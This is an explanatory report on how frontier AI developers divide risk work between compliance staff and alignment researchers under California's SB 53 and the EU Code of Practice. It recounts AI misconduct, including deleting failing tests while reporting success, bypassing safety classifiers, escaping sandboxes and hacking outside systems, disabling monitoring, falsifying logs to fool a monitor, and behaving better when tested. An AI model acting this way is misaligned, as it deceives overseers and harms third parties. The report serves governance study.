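# Compliance teams and alignment researchers inside AI companies: who is responsible for which risks

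## What compliance teams and alignment researchers each do

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Two groups of employees at these companies deal with the risk that a model does serious harm. Lawyers and compliance staff turn legal duties into company procedures and answer to regulators for them. Alignment researchers do technical work on whether a model pursues what its developers intend, and on detecting when it does not. Until 2025, most rules on severe AI risk were promises the companies wrote themselves. California and the European Union have since turned many of those promises into law, so lawyers now have to vouch for things that researchers measure. It therefore matters in practice who is responsible for which risk, and whether some risks have no one responsible for them.

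### From voluntary frameworks to binding law

A safety framework is a company's public document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its equivalent on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. With it, OpenAI set up a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing such frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, though not all of them did so quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published framework, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

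California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the European Union, a 2025 Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for both. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly describes much of SB 53 as codifying what large developers already claimed to do. Anthropic, which endorsed the California bill, argued that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning these commitments once models get more capable or competition gets harder.

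The companies responded by writing a second document. Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. It was the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework on 28 May 2026. Each company now has one document about its legal obligations and another about what it thinks safety requires, and the division of work between lawyers and researchers only roughly matches this split.

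### Alignment risk and misuse

Suppose an engineer asks a model to repair a program and run the tests. Several tests fail, and the model deletes them and reports that everything passed. Nobody attacked the system or asked for anything harmful, but the people overseeing the work now believe something false. This is a small example of alignment risk, where the danger comes from the model behaving in ways its developers didn't want. Misuse differs in that a person supplies the harmful aim, for instance by asking for help with a biological weapon, and the model complies.

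Developers look for the first kind of conduct before and after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model on its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards.) When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. These findings are fairly reassuring, but Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection,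 which makes the low count weaker evidence that such conduct is rare.

Misuse and misalignment call for different remedies. A company can limit misuse by controlling who uses a model and for what. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to anyone, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement for their successors. Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from misreporting its own work to honest customers. But both risks can lead to the same damage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws, describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, whether misuse or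 misalignment causes them.

### One release, from test to launch

Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests for its September release. They tested several versions of the model saved during training, including one without safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous questions can look less capable than it is. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how far the model could automate AI research. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment it was running in, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity. The company uses outside testers as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a document written to satisfy regulators also governs some highly technical work.

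Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in-house subject-matter experts then use the results to assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers the company's models together and appears every three to six months. Colleagues critique the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They inform the board and a separate oversight trust afterwards, but need the approval of both if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. These were the rules in April 2026, and some steps may have changed since, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on changes to governance and review. The system card that accompanies each launch updates the latest Risk Report. In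 a September update, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what it had learned from incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

At OpenAI, the equivalent body is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders from several departments. It can recommend anything from approving a deployment to requiring more tests or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Governments sometimes influence releases too. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to.

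The companies publish much less about their compliance teams. Anthropic's system card is more than two hundred pages long, and its introduction covers the company's legal obligations in a short passage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives more detail. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance with SB 53 and another, in Ireland, for compliance with the EU Code of Practice. Legal and compliance reviews check that the people who manage risk follow the framework. The Chief Compliance Officer and General Counsel may propose changes to the text, as may the heads of Preparedness, Safety Systems and security, and the legal function oversees those changes. By this account, lawyers handle the procedure and its documents, while the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't specify how much weight a lawyer's objection carries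 in the week of a launch.

### Question, evidence, audience, failure

A compliance officer asks whether the company has met its duties, while an alignment researcher asks whether the model is safe. The answers are often the same, since the duties exist to make models safer, but the companies treat the questions separately. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses the statutory definition in its compliance framework. OpenAI likewise warns that its two frameworks may define the term differently.

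Compliance teams use company records to check whether the company has written down why it accepts a model's remaining risk, reviewed its framework in the past twelve months, and published the reasons for a material change within thirty days. OpenAI has promised to do all of these. Alignment researchers study how the model behaved, using transcripts, tests and the model's internal workings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which a model under test had reached the open internet. A first pass over about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents and missed a fourth. The researchers then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

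Much still depends on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's close reading of Anthropic's November system card, complains that the company gathers data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good but objects to the one on automated research. In September, Anthropic said it remained below that threshold partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz points out that by November METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. OpenAI's compliance document also describes its threshold decisions as a holistic judgement. A lawyer can check that somebody made the judgement and wrote down the reasons, but is poorly placed to check whether it was right.

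Compliance staff write for regulators in California and at the EU's AI Office. Alignment researchers write first for colleagues and the executives who decide on a launch, then for other specialists and the public. Some of those specialists publish criticism of the work, on terms the company sets. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning on misalignment. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

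For a compliance officer, failure means a missed deadline, a false statement to a regulator or a departure from the published framework, while for an alignment researcher it means a harmful tendency that the tests did not catch. A company can file every document on time for a model with an undiscovered flaw, or release a well-behaved model and forget a filing. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, which the company says will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would show regulators that the company kept to its procedures but give alignment researchers very little information about the model.

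### The teams in between

Several other teams also work on these risks. Preparedness is OpenAI's name for its work on tracking and forecasting catastrophic risks, which covers what a model could do in the worst case, from cyberattacks to weapons. Researchers value the results as science, and lawyers need them for the disclosures the company has to make. Safeguards teams build and run the protections on a model in use. At OpenAI this is the job of the platform safety teams, which set usage policies, monitor how people and models behave in production, act against violations and pass what they learn back to the other safety teams (OpenAI, 2025). Most of this work concerns users, but the monitoring can also catch a model misbehaving on its own.

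Security staff protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. They also maintain sandboxes and access limits, which restrict both intruders and misaligned models. Policy staff deal with governments and debate what future rules should contain. Anthropic sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy in one document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which suggests that its leadership sees the four areas as parts of one job.

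A single event can cross these boundaries. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The testers told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, where it broke into other organisations' systems. This could be classed as a security, supplier management or alignment problem, and a lawyer would also have to ask whether anyone must report it.

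### How a risk can fall between teams

The model that deletes failing tests illustrates three ways a risk might end up with no one responsible for it. One is a gap in definition, where the law does not cover the risk. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, meaning more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deleting failing tests in a payroll program falls far below that threshold. The same behavior in a model that helps train its successor could matter far more, but it would be hard to link that behavior to any one incident.

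In an ownership gap, the company has assigned the risk to nobody. For example, researchers might test the model before release, and a product team might later connect it to new tools with wider permissions. Each might assume the other had checked the combination. In an information gap, one team knows about the risk but the team that must act does not. For example, a researcher spots the deleted tests in a transcript, but the staff who decide what to report to the state never hear about it.

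Companies have procedures that should prevent some of this. Under OpenAI's plan for AI safety incidents, the company collects warnings from employees, users and automated monitors, notifies the right internal teams, and then analyzes whether it must report the event. The published framework does not name the team that makes this last decision, though the internal plan may. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with most of its staff and gives them a channel for reporting breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish. These procedures show that the companies foresaw the problem, but their existence is weak evidence that they work.

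Dividing work among specialists, as hospitals and airlines also do, does not create a gap by itself either. Whether AI companies have any of these kinds of gaps is a question of fact, and outsiders can answer some parts of it more easily than others. Gaps of definition are the easiest to check because the laws are public. Gaps in ownership are harder to check because who owns a risk depends on job descriptions and organisation charts that companies seldom publish. Failures of information tend to surface only after something has gone wrong.

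## What the laws require, and of whom

SB 53 requires a company to write down how it manages catastrophic risk, publish the document and follow it, but sets no safety standard that a model must meet. Most of the duties in the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, specify a document, a date or a recipient, so they suit a compliance team. The EU Code of Practice goes further by describing which executives should hold which responsibilities. Neither text assigns duties to alignment researchers by name, but both include some that only people with their skills could carry out.

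### A company's own promises, made binding

SB 53 has two tiers of requirements. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates', must also maintain a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and send summaries about internal use to the state. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing a fine under that clause.

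The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. Four concern testing and the company's response to the results: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations the company then applies, its review of both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and its use of outside assessors. The company must also describe how it draws on national and international standards, when it updates the framework, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

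The last two items on the list, internal governance and internal use, bear most directly on who does what. The company must describe the governance practices that ensure it carries out everything else. The statute doesn't specify what form these take, so a committee, a single named officer or a chain of approvals might all qualify. The framework must also address catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This clause is the closest SB 53 comes to naming alignment risk. It could apply to a model that disables a monitor while working on company code, even if the company never releases that model. A lawyer drafting this part of the framework has to get the substance from someone who reads model transcripts.

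California does not set the thresholds or approve the text of a developer's framework. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, and the wording can become a legal question. In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI disputes the allegation and says that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework.

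*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains why the law is designed this way. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The paper also concedes that California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. SB 53 gives the state few ways to check companies' claims. The Office of Emergency Services receives their reports but has no power under the statute to inspect a model or audit a framework.

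### Which harms count in California

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 combines harm on the scale described earlier with a listed kind of conduct. Both must belong to a single incident, in which the model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
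- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity, information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage.

Alignment risk can fit under evasion of control, and some of it under unsupervised crime, but only when the harm is on the scale of a disaster and comes from a single incident. Harm that a model does gradually, across many projects, would probably fall outside the definition.

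The duty to report is narrower again. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

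Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that only the deception category can apply before anyone gets hurt. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until injury or catastrophe followed.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena object mainly to the conditions for reporting. A company often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model really deceived it or whether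 an event points to greater danger. The law requires a report only after the company has reached these conclusions, although the report is supposed to help people reach them.

Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. These summaries are the only regular channel in SB 53 through which the state might learn of misaligned conduct by an unreleased model. The state must restrict access to officials with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through records requests. Officials may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena observe that if a company has to report only the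 assessments it makes, it has a reason to make fewer or weaker ones unless the law sets a minimum. SB 53 mostly leaves that minimum to the company's framework.

The ban on misleading statements may affect a compliance team's daily work more than the incident rules do. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it matters who inside the company knew what. If alignment researchers had evidence that a safeguard was failing and the company praised it in the system card anyway, the statement might not count as reasonable even if the person who wrote the card honestly didn't know. Companies may redact trade secrets and security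 details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### The EU Code's division of responsibility

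European law deals more directly with who is responsible for a risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten safety and security commitments for companies that sign it. Every signatory must assess four "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths for loss of control to count as a systemic risk. It lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the sources of loss of control, so signatories must manage alignment risk.

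Commitment 8 divides the management of these risks into four responsibilities. The Code also describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | What the holder does | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or of product, with operational managers under them |
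| Support and monitoring | Supports and monitors that work and conducts risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product |
| Assurance | Advises the board on whether the processes are adequate | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or sub-committee, with support from internal audit and outside reviewers |

A company qualifies for this presumption only if the executive responsible for monitoring does not also run research or product. The reason is that an executive with a launch to deliver has a motive to find the remaining risk acceptable. This division of responsibilities closely resembles the three lines model in corporate risk management, which separates running an activity from monitoring it and auditing it. A company could arrange matters differently, but it would then have to persuade the AI Office that its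 responsibilities were clear without the presumption. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler rules.

Under this arrangement, the people who build and sell the models own alignment risk. The Code's examples of suitable job titles include no lawyer or compliance officer. A general counsel could probably take the monitoring role, because legal work is neither research nor product, but would need technical staff to conduct the assessments. Where alignment researchers should report is less obvious. If they report to the head of research, they work for an owner of the risk, and someone outside research still has to monitor what they do. If they reported to the monitoring executive, they would be more independent but somewhat further from the teams that train the models.

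The company's management must also oversee whether the people assigned these roles have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters a great deal because thorough tests of a frontier model use the same scarce machines that other teams want for training. Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues list possible signs of one, including leaders who explain the framework to staff, people who feel free to challenge decisions, anonymous surveys that confirm this, and no retaliation against those who take concerns to the authorities. A company could lack one of these without breaching the Code.

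Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

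A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting period. A cybersecurity breach falls under the five-day rule even if no one is injured, so the rule would cover the theft of model weights that a company would not have to report to California.

Companies must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within sixty days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. Lawyers can file such a report but would need researchers to write much of it. The Code also requires companies to keep track of relevant information before a serious incident happens, because by the time they notice one, the evidence is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". The Code treats this information gap, described earlier,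 as a normal hazard of large organisations.

### Other states, and consumer protection law

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the Californian model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Arnold and Llerena note that they define a critical safety incident identically. Misaligned behavior that injures nobody can therefore fall outside the reporting rules in all three states. New York sets a stricter deadline, 72 hours to report an incident, and higher penalties, up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Arnold and Llerena criticize some states, including Illinois, for limiting how far officials may share what they learn about internal use. They fear that important findings could stay within a state agency that has little authority to act.

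Consumer protection law applies regardless of how many deaths or how much financial damage a practice causes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including deceptive public claims about safety. If a developer tells customers that it constantly monitors its agents when it does not, the agency can act before a catastrophe occurs. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described reports from the start of October 2026 that an FTC probe of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs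 testify in expanding AI safety probe* then reported that the agency also wanted testimony from executives. A subpoena does not establish wrongdoing, but it can bring an alignment team's internal records before a regulator that has no particular expertise in alignment.

### Enforcement so far

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. OpenAI itself had disclosed the hack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott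 Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November under laws older than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It does not cite SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged conduct and binding orders to stop it, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalty for a single violation is far smaller than under SB 53, but SB 53's enforcement clause provides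 only for a fine. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more to the company than either sum.

California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

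In October OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cited the disclosure in the complaint against the company. Lawyers at other companies might now advise researchers to publish less, but concealment also carries legal risks, especially where a company has already made reassuring public claims.

Four days before the state sued, four nonprofit groups used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Separately, a coalition of fifteen states has demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

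The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties under the AI Act began to apply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The AI Office treats what companies send it as confidential, so the public could be unaware of the early stages of enforcement.

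### Three findings under these rules

The three invented cases below show how the definitions apply to particular findings. In each, the company is a large frontier developer that has signed the EU Code.

SB 53 attaches no consequence to a model being near a threshold unless the company's own framework does. If evaluators find before a launch that a new model gives almost enough help with a pathogen to cross the company's bioweapons threshold, that finding is not an incident under the California law, so the fifteen-day reporting deadline does not apply. The company must still apply the mitigations that its framework calls for and review them before it deploys the model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also publish a summary of the assessment and its results by the day of release.

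The Code covers such near misses. A company must leave a safety margin, partly because its testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. If the company can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going ahead. It normally sends the AI Office the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Office can allow up to fifteen more business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. Many people would notice this finding, because the evaluators have a result to compare with a written threshold, outside testers may have seen something similar, and compliance staff need the result to complete the launch documents.

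The second case happens during ordinary work inside the company. An engineer asks a model to fix code in a training system. Several tests fail, and the model alters the log so that an automated monitor records a pass. Another engineer discovers this a week later, and nobody has been harmed.

The episode fits much of California's deception category, because the model used a deceptive technique against its developer to defeat monitoring, and nobody had designed an evaluation to provoke it. The category would not apply if the model had deceived only an outside customer. The duty to report then depends on whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena regard this as the hardest condition to meet even for the Hugging Face hack, in which models broke into another company's servers. A falsified log on a routine project would very probably not meet it.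 The argument for reporting would be stronger if the model had been working on the safety tests for its successor, but competent lawyers could still disagree.

If the episode qualifies, the company has fifteen days from discovery to report it. The statute does not specify whether discovery means the day the engineer saw the altered log or the day somebody recognised the episode as a critical safety incident. If it doesn't qualify, the state might read about it in the next summary on internal use, perhaps three months later, provided the company's risk assessment covers it.

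Under the EU Code the altered log is not a serious incident, because no serious harm followed. It might be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The company would have to update its Model Report if the episode materially undermined its case that the model's risks were acceptable. It would have a "reasonable amount of time" to do so, then five business days to give the AI Office the new version. A model never put on the market may have no Model Report, although the episode could still affect the report on a similar model already on sale.

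The engineer who found the log knows what happened, but the compliance team learns of it only if that engineer, or someone on a safety team, thinks it worth passing on. An automated alert would normally inform the compliance team if they forgot to, but in this case the model has deceived the monitor that should have sent it.

In the third case, a model does very well on tests of honesty and obedience. An alignment researcher reads transcripts from ordinary use and finds that the model cuts more corners in them than in the tests. Its written reasoning suggests that it often recognises a test and behaves better as a result.

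California sets no clear deadline for dealing with a researcher's discovery that a model behaves well when it recognises a test. This behaviour is not obviously a deceptive technique, and its link to catastrophic risk would be hard to demonstrate. If the researcher found it with an evaluation designed to elicit it, the law's definition of a safety incident would exclude what the model did in that evaluation. The company must still summarise its risk assessments at launch, and the ban on misleading statements applies to what it publishes. If it knew that the model had recognised the tests, it could not easily defend the high scores as evidence of low catastrophic risk. But this protection works only if the researcher's finding reaches the people who write the system card.

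Samwald and colleagues anticipated a very similar case. Their definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and under-performs or otherwise undermines oversight, and their list of risk sources includes a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. They also expect evaluations to have external validity, meaning the results should be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A finding before launch would therefore belong in the Model Report released with the model. A later finding that materially undermined the earlier evaluations would require an update within a reasonable time.

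If a model behaved better in tests than in use, hardly anyone outside the alignment team would be able to notice. A compliance officer would think the model's file looked better than most, because the scores are high and the documents are complete. The AI Office receives at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, but those could all show a well-behaved model. A customer might catch the model cutting corners but would have no reason to connect this with its test scores.

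## What organisational theory predicts

SB 53 and the EU Code leave companies to design much of their own compliance, so their effect depends on how companies use that freedom. Scholars have studied how banks, hospitals, schools and employers handled similar choices. Some expect clear roles and independent checks to bring daily work into line with the law, while others expect companies to add offices and documents without changing the work much. Nearly all the evidence comes from other industries, but each theory implies signs that outsiders could look for at an AI company.

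### Three lines

Commitment 8 of the EU Code resembles the three lines model, which divides risk work among people with different motives. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised the model in 2020 and considers it suitable for organisations of any size.

The first line does the work and manages its risks. At an AI developer, it consists of the research and product teams. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, would make research leads responsible for the risks of their own projects and an executive, such as the chief technology officer, ultimately responsible. The second line supplies expertise, monitors the first and challenges it. It includes compliance and risk management, according to CPA Quebec's *Corporate Governance*. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board. Auditors who take on management duties lose their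 independence, as Chartered IIA's *New lines* explains, so someone else has to audit those duties.

Suppose a research team builds a monitor to catch AI agents that tamper with logs. The team owns the risk that the monitor misses some. Someone in the second line asks how often it fails, checks the figure against the company's safety framework and objects if it is too high. An auditor later checks whether that person got the real figure and whether anyone acted on the objection. Alignment researchers could sit in either of the first two lines. Those who built the monitor are in the first, while colleagues who attack it to find weaknesses do something closer to second-line work, provided they report to a different manager.

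The scheme is widely used, at least outside technology. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed it. Among financial institutions in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 96% in 2021. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the scheme reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns only internal audit and comes from a small survey that measured impressions. In that survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units did.

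Critics say that first-line managers are rewarded for profit, that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge them, and that people relax when they think someone else is checking. They also point out that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. This problem looks serious at AI companies, where a compliance officer may depend on researchers to explain what a transcript means. If the scheme works there anyway, outsiders should eventually hear of a launch that someone outside research delayed, or of an audit finding that led the board to change something.

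### Internal audit at AI developers

In 2022 Schuett saw no public sign that AI laboratories had adopted the three lines of defence model. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued for the third line, internal audit, because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. Schuett also concedes that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out four design choices for such a function in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

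Audits differ first in scope. In the previous section's example, a model altered a log so that its monitor recorded a pass. A model-level audit would examine how often the model does this kind of thing and whether the company's tests measure it properly. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly. A system-level audit would check whether the log resists tampering and whether an alert reaches someone who can stop the agent. Ordinary IT auditors could do much of this, though they could not tell how often the model will try to tamper. A governance-level audit would trace whether the people who decided to keep using the model knew about the log. This is the cheapest audit and its findings stay current longest, but it can miss what is happening in the technical systems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax,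 a credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers then exploited.

A company must also decide who does the auditing. Its own employees know the systems and can keep confidential information inside the company, but outsiders may doubt that they are impartial. Auditors who come from the safety team might also end up reviewing controls they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company has to share more sensitive material with it, and the firm may also want to sell consulting services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in specialists. As a precedent, they cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. The review was based mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, which protected the underlying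 evidence but left METR dependent on those answers.

It is hard to decide how often to audit AI developers because they release models so quickly. Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of roughly one major model release every 110 days, so a developer audited annually would release about three models between audits. They think annual reviews suit governance and recommend extra ones after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability. A rapid review can give limited assurance in six to eight weeks. More frequent audits also take more time from the safety staff who answer auditors' questions.

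The last decision is what auditors may see, which could range from organisation charts and policies, through internal reports and staff interviews, to logs, code and evaluation results. Deeper access gives auditors better evidence but creates more ways for secrets to leak. Companies could reduce this risk by giving different auditors different levels of access, letting them inspect material in a sealed environment, or setting time limits on access.

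Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in late 2025 that outside checks at AI developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The procedural review in Anthropic's policy is one exception, at least as written. An auditor who sees only a company's policies can find faults only in the policies, so how much access a company says its auditors have is a better sign of serious auditing than whether it has an audit team.

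### Structures that drift from the work

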